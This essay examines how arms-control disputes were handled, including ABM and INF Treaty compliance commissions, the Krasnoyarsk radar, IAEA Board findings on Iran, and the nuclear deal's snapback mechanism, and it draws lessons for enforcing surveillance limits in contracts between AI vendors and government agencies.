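In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and the tracking could have been a first step in turning the SA-5 into a missile defence. The United States raised the matter in the commission. The Soviets answered that they had never tested an air defence radar in that way, and that the treaty allowed them to use radars for safety and measurement at a test range. The tracking stopped soon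 afterwards. The two countries also agreed on a definition of "in an ABM mode", which the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces. The commission's interpretation of the phrase was authoritative because both sides had accepted it.

The Soviets also objected to the prefabricated shelters, of about 2,700 square feet, that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos from 1973 while modernising the silos. They said the shelters hid the silos from satellites, and a companion agreement to the ABM Treaty prohibited deliberate concealment. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it made them almost 50% smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 when the Soviets were still unhappy.

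Neither country admitted a violation in these cases, and the commission did not have to decide whether one had occurred. An AI vendor and an agency could settle their dispute over the search of phone records after the protest in the same way. The agency would stop running such searches while maintaining that they were never "surveillance", and the vendor would drop its complaint. This would protect people at the next protest but provide no remedy for the four thousand people already on the list.

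The parties can even replace a limit by agreement. Under START, a treaty on long-range weapons in force from 1994 to 2009, Russia could not add warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 it tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different from existing ones, but the RS-24 looked like the Topol-M. According to Podvig and Woolf, the treaty's joint commission agreed that Russia could mark the RS-24 by attaching a red-painted box to the missile's container. The United States had apparently decided that the issue was not worth disputing. That was a reasonable choice for two governments whose own security was at stake. A similar agreement between a vendor and an agency about a limit on surveillance would be more troubling, because the limit protects people who belong to neither organisation.

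The commission did not help a country that had failed to get its reading into the text. In 1972 the Americans wanted to cap the size of "light" missiles, but the Soviets refused to accept a definition, so the US delegation announced its own. The Soviets later built the SS-19, which exceeded it, and the commission eventually handed the question to the negotiators of the next treaty. Graybeal told the senators that such one-sided statements "are not binding". OpenAI's public explanation that its contract locks in today's surveillance law would have the same weakness if the department never agreed to that reading.

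However, Graybeal did not want every term defined. He said the Soviets might have responded to a precise limit on testing "in an ABM mode" by designing a test just outside it, while general wording left more room to challenge them.

### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Work had been going on for several years. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the edge of a country can detect incoming missiles, but a large one in the interior might also track them overhead and guide interceptors towards them. Radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so the negotiators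 had reason to restrict them especially tightly.

The two sides disagreed about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, though everyone could see where it stood and which way it faced. Its purpose mattered because the siting rule applied only to early warning radars, and the treaty's agreed statements exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviets said it was for tracking satellites. They also suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The Americans raised the case in the commission in 1983 and publicly accused the Soviets of a violation the next year.

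The Americans could use the radar's design to test the Soviet explanation that it was for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede that it would be poorly suited to that purpose. Some of their colleagues had privately gone further. The Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote in a note of 24 December 1986, since translated and published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience.

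In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of the US Congress inspect the unfinished radar site for four hours. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that they saw no violation "at this time", while Podvig and Woolf write that they found the radar's location and orientation in conflict with the treaty. Both accounts could be right, since the treaty forbade countries to "deploy" such a radar and this one was not yet working. Asia Times reports that the delegation thought it was an early-warning radar and so violated the letter of the treaty but not its spirit. The visitors doubted that it could manage a missile defence, and also that it was meant to track satellites.

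The Reagan administration therefore had a strong case that the Soviet Union had broken the rule, but a weaker case that the violation was dangerous. It also had a motive to press the case, because a Soviet violation helped answer critics who said the United States was the one undermining the treaty. Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the whole country against missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not allow.

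The Soviets replied with accusations about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit. The Soviets also offered to stop building their own radar, and later to dismantle it in return for concessions. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offering to take it down if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, though he thought dismantling it would be a pity and preferred to share it for peaceful purposes.

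The Americans insisted on unconditional dismantling, but disagreed about whether to call the radar a "material breach", a finding that can entitle the other side to suspend or end a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed doing so at a White House meeting in July 1988. They won time to try other pressure, and US officials reportedly told the Soviets that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood.

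In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar station. The next month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the ABM treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

The Americans could present their evidence and test the Soviet explanation in the commission, but this did not produce the Soviet admission. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the Reagan administration played down the commission during its first term and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion harder. This may have caused some delay, but the commission needed Soviet consent, so it was never likely to settle the case until the Soviet leadership wanted to.

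### What "currently consisting of" meant

While the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviets of violating the ABM treaty at Krasnoyarsk, it announced a new reading of the treaty. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", according to Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*. These would include the space-based lasers and particle beams that SDI's planners wanted to test. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument for what became known as the broad reading.

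The dispute turned on how three parts of the treaty fitted together.

| Text | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II: an ABM system counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars | The list describes the technology of 1972. A laser that does the same job also counts. | The list defines the term. A laser falls outside it. |
| Article V: no developing, testing or deploying of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles | No one may test a laser defence in space. | The ban covers only interceptors, launchers and radars. |
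| Agreed Statement D: if systems based on "other physical principles" appear, the parties will discuss limits on them | A country may develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land, but needs agreement to deploy it. | A country may develop and test a laser anywhere, and needs agreement only to deploy it. |

Supporters of the broad reading relied heavily on Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty that dealt with future technology. They argued that the statement would be superfluous if Article II already covered such technology, as the narrow reading held. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (May 1987) makes this argument, but it also insists that SDI testing was "vital to American national survival", which does not help to establish what the negotiators meant in 1972.

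Sofaer also appealed to the secret negotiating record. He argued that the Soviets had resisted a ban on devices nobody could yet describe, so neither country had accepted one. An internal State Department memorandum partly supports him. It says that the United States had tried and "failed" to ban any device capable of substituting for the listed components, and that Agreed Statement D was a compromise. The negotiators faced Hart's problem of incomplete contracts.

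Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, answered Sofaer in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. They defended the narrow reading from the treaty's text, its purpose and both governments' conduct since 1972. This reading answers the charge that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous. Article V does not ban fixed land-based systems, so a country could lawfully develop a laser at a test range, but the statement keeps it from deploying the laser without agreement. The word "currently" is also hard to explain if the list was meant to be complete.

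Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. The Soviets said it would open the way to violations, and many European allies objected. But Paul Nitze, who had also served on the delegation and was now advising Reagan, came to accept Sofaer's legal argument.

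Nitze had at first been more worried about the government's earlier statements. The day after the broadcast, he reminded McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that official statements to Congress and the allies had always applied Article V to substitute components, whatever physical principles they used. Within weeks, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would follow the narrow reading in practice, although the administration still considered the broad reading legally justified.

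### The Senate holds the executive to its word

The government could abandon a promise of this kind whenever it wanted, but Congress imposed a firmer check. Senator Sam Nunn, who became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in 1987, studied the negotiating record and the 1972 hearings and reported his findings to the Senate that March. He concluded that Nixon's officials had presented the narrow reading to senators, who had approved the treaty on that understanding. Later that year, Congress restricted SDI money to tests that fit the narrow reading.

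In May 1988 the Senate went further when it approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. It attached a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval, as shown by the text and by what the administration had authoritatively told senators. A later president could adopt a different reading only with the Senate's consent or through a new law. Reagan ratified the treaty but said the condition could not reduce his constitutional powers.

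He had a respectable argument. The Soviet Union had not taken part in the Senate's hearings, so testimony there might bind the United States to a stricter treaty than the Soviets had accepted. Graybeal had made a related point in 1979, when he told senators that presentations to Congress "should not change the meaning of the language". But by 1985 the Soviets were publicly defending the narrow reading, so the argument had little force in the ABM case. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

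The American executive was roughly like an agency that signs a contract with a limit in it and later finds that the limit obstructs a new project. It had the secret record, its own lawyers and the means to act on their opinion. Neither the Soviets nor the joint commission could make it change its position, but Congress could, because it paid for the tests and the Senate would have to approve the next treaty.

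Congress could do the same with AI contracts by requiring the Department of War to say how it interprets "surveillance" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", and refusing to fund uses outside that interpretation. But this check depends on knowing the interpretation. McFarlane announced his interpretation of the ABM treaty on television, whereas the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on the agencies' reading of "search" stayed secret past the legal deadline for its release. Congress may also be less interested in checking the president when his allies control it, and Nunn's report came a few months after Democrats had won control of the Senate.

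Settling the broad question still left much to interpret. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's lawyer, agreed in 1987 that the real issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov the idea of listing the new technologies and setting a capability threshold for each, below which a device would not count. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, at three million watt-square metres (average power multiplied by antenna area).

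The treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, and the two countries later tried to set thresholds for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would comply if they were not tested against targets that exceeded a speed or range limit. Each country would still judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

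### A missile tested in two halves

The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed sea- and air-launched missiles with the same ranges. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed all the missiles it covered. Inspectors could visit bases and watch a missile factory until their rights expired in 2001. After that, each country had only its own satellites and other intelligence. The treaty also had a joint commission, the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either side asked.

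The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation, and said so publicly in July 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the case that Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, made in 2018. He said Russia had tested a cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range "well over" 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, but to less than 500 kilometres. Coats argued that although each test might look lawful alone, together they gave Russia a mobile land missile of the forbidden range, the 9M729.

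Graybeal had warned about this kind of designing around a rule. It also made the violation hard to prove, because the case depended on whether the two tests used the same missile, which Russia denied. A satellite photograph of a launcher would not settle that question. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that proof would require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Showing Russia the intercepts could have revealed how to prevent further interception. The Americans shared some of this intelligence with NATO allies, who supported their conclusion, but according to Podvig and Woolf, they never released the decisive evidence to Russia or the public.

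The United States did give Russia some information. The State Department's 2018 compliance report lists the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the companies that built the system, and the coordinates of tests. But according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, US officials first named the missile publicly in November 2017, more than three years after the public accusation. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly identify the missile before then, but that the "piecemeal and opaque" way the Americans made their case hindered any solution.

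Russia denied the American charges and made its own. It said that American target missiles, armed drones and the MK-41 launchers in Romania broke the treaty. The United States used those launchers for missile defence, but its navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type at sea. Some of the Russian complaints dated from 2000 or 2001, so Russia had not invented them all in response to the 9M729 accusation, but they still let it answer every American charge with another.

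The two countries did not convene the commission until November 2016, its first meeting in 13 years, as Reif (2016) reported in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union, also attended. The United States and Russia each raised their concerns but made no progress. At a second meeting, in December 2017, the parties jointly endorsed the treaty but did not agree about the missile. The White House later counted more than 30 meetings of all kinds over nearly six years.

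Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty. OK, show it* proposed that the commission arrange for Russia to exhibit a 9M729 to American experts. In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly 500 kilometres, provided the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and explained that the missile was longer than a lawful model because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away.

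The Americans were right that experts could learn little about the missile's range from a canister in a hall, and Russia could have arranged for a test flight to fall short of the full range. But experts allowed to measure the fuel tank might have learned something useful, and refusing to look gave Russia an easy reply. By then the experts had probably had no influence on the decision for months. President Trump had said in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. It gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

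### Why one government confessed and the other did not

The evidence is part of the answer. The Americans could describe the Krasnoyarsk radar openly, and the Soviets could not quickly move or turn it. Both governments agreed on its location, so they could argue about its purpose and check the Soviet explanation against its design. In the INF dispute, the United States and Russia never agreed on what Russia had fired from the fixed launcher. A vendor whose only proof is a classified log would be in a similar position to the Americans in 2014.

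Better evidence alone would probably not have produced a confession. Katayev's note shows that at least one Soviet official understood the violation nearly three years before Gorbachev gave way. By then, holding out threatened START, which Gorbachev wanted, because the radar was an obstacle to winning the votes the treaty needed in the American Senate. Graybeal had advised against linking one compliance dispute to another, but linking this one to a treaty the Soviets wanted seems to have worked. Conceding was also easier because the radar was unfinished and of doubtful military value, and because planning for it had begun under Leonid Brezhnev, so Gorbachev could treat it as somebody else's mistake.

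Russia had much less to gain by confessing in 2019. It had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729, a missile probably in development under Vladimir Putin by the mid-2000s. Russia had threatened to leave the INF Treaty as early as 2007, according to NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019), and relations had worsened since. The Obama administration wanted to preserve the treaty but apparently expected Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to correct it. The Trump administration was more sceptical of arms control generally and had begun research on an American missile of the same range.

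The two cases differ in too many ways to say which difference decided the outcome. Podvig and Woolf put most weight on whether both governments still wanted the treaty. That explanation also fits the quieter disputes, since the Americans shrank their silo shelters while both countries were negotiating the next agreement. It suggests that a joint commission between a vendor and an agency would work best while each needed the other, and worst when the agency had a substitute ready.

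Withdrawal was also a poor remedy for the original complaint. It allowed the United States to build missiles that the treaty had banned, but it released Russia from the same ban, so the 9M729 became lawful on the day the treaty ended. A vendor that terminates its contract over a forbidden search likewise frees the agency from the contract's ban on such searches.

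## Iran's nuclear programme: inspectors report, a board votes, any party can restore sanctions

The Soviet-American commissions could not find a violation unless the accused country agreed. Governments worried about Iran's nuclear programme have tried two ways around that problem. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own inspectors, a board of 35 governments decides by majority vote whether a country has broken its commitments. The 2015 nuclear deal went further and allowed any one party to bring back UN sanctions, even if Iran's allies objected.

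As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it must declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Neither agreement forbids Iran to enrich uranium, which can then be used in a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The agency's findings against Iran have mostly concerned what it failed to declare or explain.

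### Inspectors, a Director General and 35 governments

Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1956 Statute sets out the procedure. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the country to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the country still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help, and the agency's members can suspend the country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every country must apply.

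The inspectors therefore establish what happened, the Board decides whether it counts as a violation, and the Council decides on any serious penalty. The agency's staff may not take instructions from any government, but the Board's members are governments and can vote according to their relations with the accused country. The outgoing Board gives some seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice always include the United States, Russia and China, and the agency's full membership elects the rest by region. The Board can find a violation by a simple majority of those voting yes or no, and no member has a veto.

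A country that loses a Board vote has little chance of appeal. The standard safeguards agreement sends most disputes with the agency to arbitration, but not disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion to weapons. The Board therefore has nearly final authority over interpretation, which neither the Soviet-American commissions nor OpenAI's planned working group had.

### A word without a definition

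Neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreements define "non-compliance". Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, noted in *Defining Noncompliance* that the Board had by then found five countries in non-compliance without settling what the word meant. Taken literally, Article XII.C would cover a breach of any condition in an agreement, including a bookkeeping error, so the Board would have to send trivial cases to the Security Council. Carlson argued that a breach should count only if it has actual or potential significance for making weapons, since the Statute links non-compliance to international peace and security.

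Under that test, the Board judges how much the material matters for weapons, whether the breaches form a pattern, whether the country hid them, and whether it obstructed the inspectors afterwards. In 2004 and 2005 the Board considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt and did not find either country in non-compliance. According to Carlson, neither country showed signs of a weapons purpose or plans to scale up, and neither obstructed the investigation.

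Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, favoured stricter rules because he feared that politics would decide such cases. Carlson thought this too rigid and wanted agreed guidelines, which Australia had suggested in 2004 but the Board had not adopted when Carlson wrote. Graybeal saw advantages in vague wording under the ABM Treaty, where an accused party could refuse a reading it disliked. An undefined term is riskier for a country before the IAEA's Board, because the country cannot refuse the Board's reading.

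The standard of proof also favours the inspectors. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. Carlson explains that a country about to be caught would probably shut inspectors out and argue about whether doing so was a violation. That tactic would work if the agency had to prove that a bomb programme existed. Instead, once inspectors find significant undeclared material of unknown purpose, the country has to show that the purpose was peaceful.

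A contract could apply the same standard to an AI usage limit, so that a missing log counted against the agency, as withholding a log could under the Navy's arbitration rules. That would be harsh on an agency that lost a log through a technical fault, so the decision-maker would need some discretion to distinguish a fault from concealment, as the Board does.

### From breach to non-compliance, 2003 to 2006

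The investigation of Iran began after allegations in 2002 that it was building undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak. In November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had failed over many years to declare nuclear material, what it had done with the material, and where, but he did not use the word "non-compliance".

Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, explains why. The Bush administration wanted the word "non-compliance" because it expected the Statute to send the case to the Security Council automatically. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want the case sent there yet. ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who told him that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it. They also saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance" and "breach". He chose "breaches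 of its obligation to comply", and the Board used the same wording. Carlson, by contrast, reads the Statute to mean that the inspectors decide whether the facts warrant the word "non-compliance" and the Director General must pass on their report.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), bases the finding on the failures and breaches in ElBaradei's report of November 2003. The Board had known these facts for 22 months before it declared them non-compliance. It also noted that Iran had since made "good progress" in correcting the breaches.

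The diplomatic situation had changed more than the evidence. Kerr, in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, reports that Iran suspended enrichment work during its talks with the Europeans, then in August 2005 restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The talks broke down, and the Europeans joined the American push. Yet the suspension was voluntary, and Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to run the plant under inspection. Carlson, who thought Iran's non-compliance was already clear in 2003, says governments held back because Iran might stop cooperating or leave the NPT, and because they doubted the Security Council could agree on a response.

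On the day of the vote, ElBaradei told reporters that he had reported breaches and that "It is for the Board to make the judgement" whether they amounted to non-compliance (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran*, 2005). He said that the Board also had to decide whether to tell the Security Council, which was "clearly a policy judgement".

The finding passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Its sponsors had wanted to report Iran to the Council immediately, but postponed that step to win support. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen switched from abstaining to voting yes (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005; Iran Watch, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2006). Some of the other changes came from new members joining the Board.

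New evidence may have persuaded some Board members to vote yes. On 31 January the agency had reported information suggesting that the programme might have a military side. But a bargain probably mattered more to Russia and China. Kerr writes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that they had agreed on 30 January to vote yes, in return for a promise that the Council would take no action until after the Board's March meeting.

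In response to the board's vote, Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that let inspectors visit places it had not declared, and had the agency take down cameras that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. A week after the vote, it began testing enrichment. That summer, the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions.

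Inspectors lost access because the Board had acted on their reports. Inspectors of AI contracts could lose access in the same way if the agency could respond to an unwelcome finding by restricting what they may read. The contract would have to guarantee their access, including after a finding, unlike the extra access that Iran had granted voluntarily.

### The second finding

The Board's next finding against Iran came almost twenty years after the first, and again it postponed the report.

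| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance; report to the Security Council postponed | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance again; report postponed | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must account for its enriched uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
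| 10 June 2026 | The non-compliance continues; report postponed | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The evidence in 2025 concerned old sites. The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three that Iran had not declared: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that they belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites and concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it somewhere unknown. Iran had cleaned up locations and given explanations that the agency considered technically implausible.

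The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time with questions about this undeclared material, and that the agency could not verify that none had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, and two members did not vote, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). Iran called it a "political resolution" and announced a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports.

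Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). Iran suspended cooperation and afterwards gave inspectors only occasional access to undamaged sites. In the autumn Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections of the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board's November resolution (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). Russia, China and Niger voted against that resolution (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025).

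The Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline, and the Board put off reporting Iran for fifteen months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany went through each postponement in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), and admitted that the Board had "deferred its statutory reporting obligation". They said the Board's patience had not improved Iran's cooperation, and that Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period.

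The Board then reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, about seven years after the agency began asking about the sites and more than twenty years after most of the work there had ended. A vendor could hardly wait that long. The delay gave diplomats time, but for most of its last year inspectors could not check the material that worried governments most, Iran's near weapons-grade uranium. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the agency has not been able to verify the stock since the bombing. The stock was about 440 kilograms, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

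### Technical or political?

Iran has objected to the Board's decisions in much the same terms for two decades. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) said the divided vote showed "the absence of international consensus" and pressure by certain powers. In September 2026 Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the report to the Council a "political tool". Iran, Russia and China jointly said that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

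The history gives Iran some support. The Board delayed acting on the 2003 evidence until talks failed. In December 2015, with the nuclear deal about to take effect, it closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, although the agency had just reported that Iran had not cooperated enough to resolve every concern. Findlay wrote soon afterwards that votes against accused countries had been losing support from one case to the next. He thought growing politicisation was part of the reason, and also mentioned harder technical questions and ambiguous data. Support for votes against Iran has recovered a little since June 2025, though the Board's membership changes every year.

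These points concern when the Board acted and what it called the result, not the facts. Iran corrected many of the breaches reported in 2003, which implies that they happened, and it has never given the agency a credible account of the uranium at Turquzabad. Russia and China also voted to send the case to the Council in 2006, when they thought it useful, so they have not always considered the matter purely technical. The Statute gives the judgment to governments, and they can hardly keep politics out of deciding how serious a breach is. Carlson argues that using judgment "does not necessarily entail politicization", provided the Board is consistent. Without guidelines, though, a country that loses has few ways to check whether the Board was consistent.

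Iran's newer objection is stronger. Najafi argued that the war made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi complained that the countries that attacked the sites used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. The United States, one of the attackers, had proposed that resolution with the Europeans. However, the finding of non-compliance came before the bombing and concerned other places. Iran has also failed to send updated written reports on its nuclear material, which do not require anyone to enter the damaged tunnels. Iran could reply that reporting where its uranium is would help the countries bombing it choose targets. An intelligence agency would make a similar objection if a panel asked for the log of a secret search.

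The agency separates factual findings, which a technical body can be trusted to make, from the judgment of whether they amount to a violation, on which it has no special authority. Inspectors can determine whether particles at a warehouse are man-made uranium, and an engineer with access to the log could determine whether a model had combined months of location records for four thousand phones. Someone would still have to judge whether that was "mass surveillance", and if a panel of governments or companies did so, the losing side could complain about their motives, as Iran does. Keeping the engineer's report separate would at least limit that complaint to the judgment.

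### How snapback works

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted stricter inspections and tight limits on its enriched uranium, and the others agreed to lift sanctions in return. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231.

All eight participants sat on a joint commission, which normally worked by consensus. But if Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspicious site, five of the eight members could decide what Iran should do, so Iran, Russia and China could not block the other five. The Soviet-American commissions had no such exception.

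For other complaints against Iran, the deal and resolution 2231 set out these steps:

1. A participant takes its complaint to the joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers can take up to 15 more days. Either side can also ask a three-member advisory board for an opinion, which binds nobody.
3. The commission has five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining country is still dissatisfied and believes the problem is "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council.
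5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If the Council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

The last two steps are the "snapback". Normally the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them, so Russia or China could protect Iran. Under snapback, the Council must instead vote to keep sanctions off, and the earlier sanctions return automatically if that resolution fails (UN News, 2025). Russia cannot use its veto to make the Council adopt the resolution. The United States, Britain or France could complain and then veto it. Germany could also complain but has no veto, so it would need one of those three to use theirs, or at least seven Council members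 to withhold their votes.

Only the complaining country had to find that Iran had broken the deal. The commission and the advisory board could give views, and the Council could disagree, but a permanent member's own belief was enough to bring the sanctions back. This made the threat credible, and Iran accepted it to get sanctions relief. A country could complain in bad faith. The main deterrent was that using snapback would probably destroy the deal, because Iran had warned in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side.

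A contract for an AI model could reverse the default in the same way. Once the vendor gave notice, the agency's permission to search bulk location data might lapse after a fixed period unless a panel voted to continue it. This would remove the advantage that the agency gets from delay in the ordinary disputes process. Thirty days would still be too long to stop the search after the protest, but the lapse could stop a programme of such searches. The clause would also need to specify who may give notice, which resolution 2231 left open to argument.

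### The United States tries in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits in stages. In August 2020, the United States asked the Security Council to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance and claimed to have started the 30-day clock.

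The United States argued that it was still a "participant" in the deal, whatever it had done since, because Resolution 2231 lists the participants by name and the Council had never removed it from the list. Other governments answered that a country must take part in the deal to count as a participant, and the White House had announced in 2018 that the United States was ceasing to participate. Russia also cited an older principle, that a party which disowns its obligations under an agreement cannot keep its rights under it. John Bolton, who strongly opposed the deal and was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left it, also thought the United States had lost the right to use snapback.

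Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to object. The resolution required the president to put forward a draft if nobody else did, but Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said it could not act without agreement among the members, and no vote took place. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions were back because the Council had not adopted a resolution within 30 days. Almost everyone else acted as if the sanctions had not returned. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he could not proceed while it was uncertain whether snapback had occurred, so the UN did not revive its committee or experts to oversee the sanctions. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the notification.

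The American case was stronger on the wording alone than the reaction suggested, because the drafters did not say that a country stops being a participant when it leaves. But the wording barely addresses a country that broke the deal first and then wanted to punish Iran for breaking it in response, and it would be strange if the drafters had meant to help such a country. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, but the other governments settled it in practice by refusing to act. They could do this only because the UN and its members would have had to carry out the sanctions.

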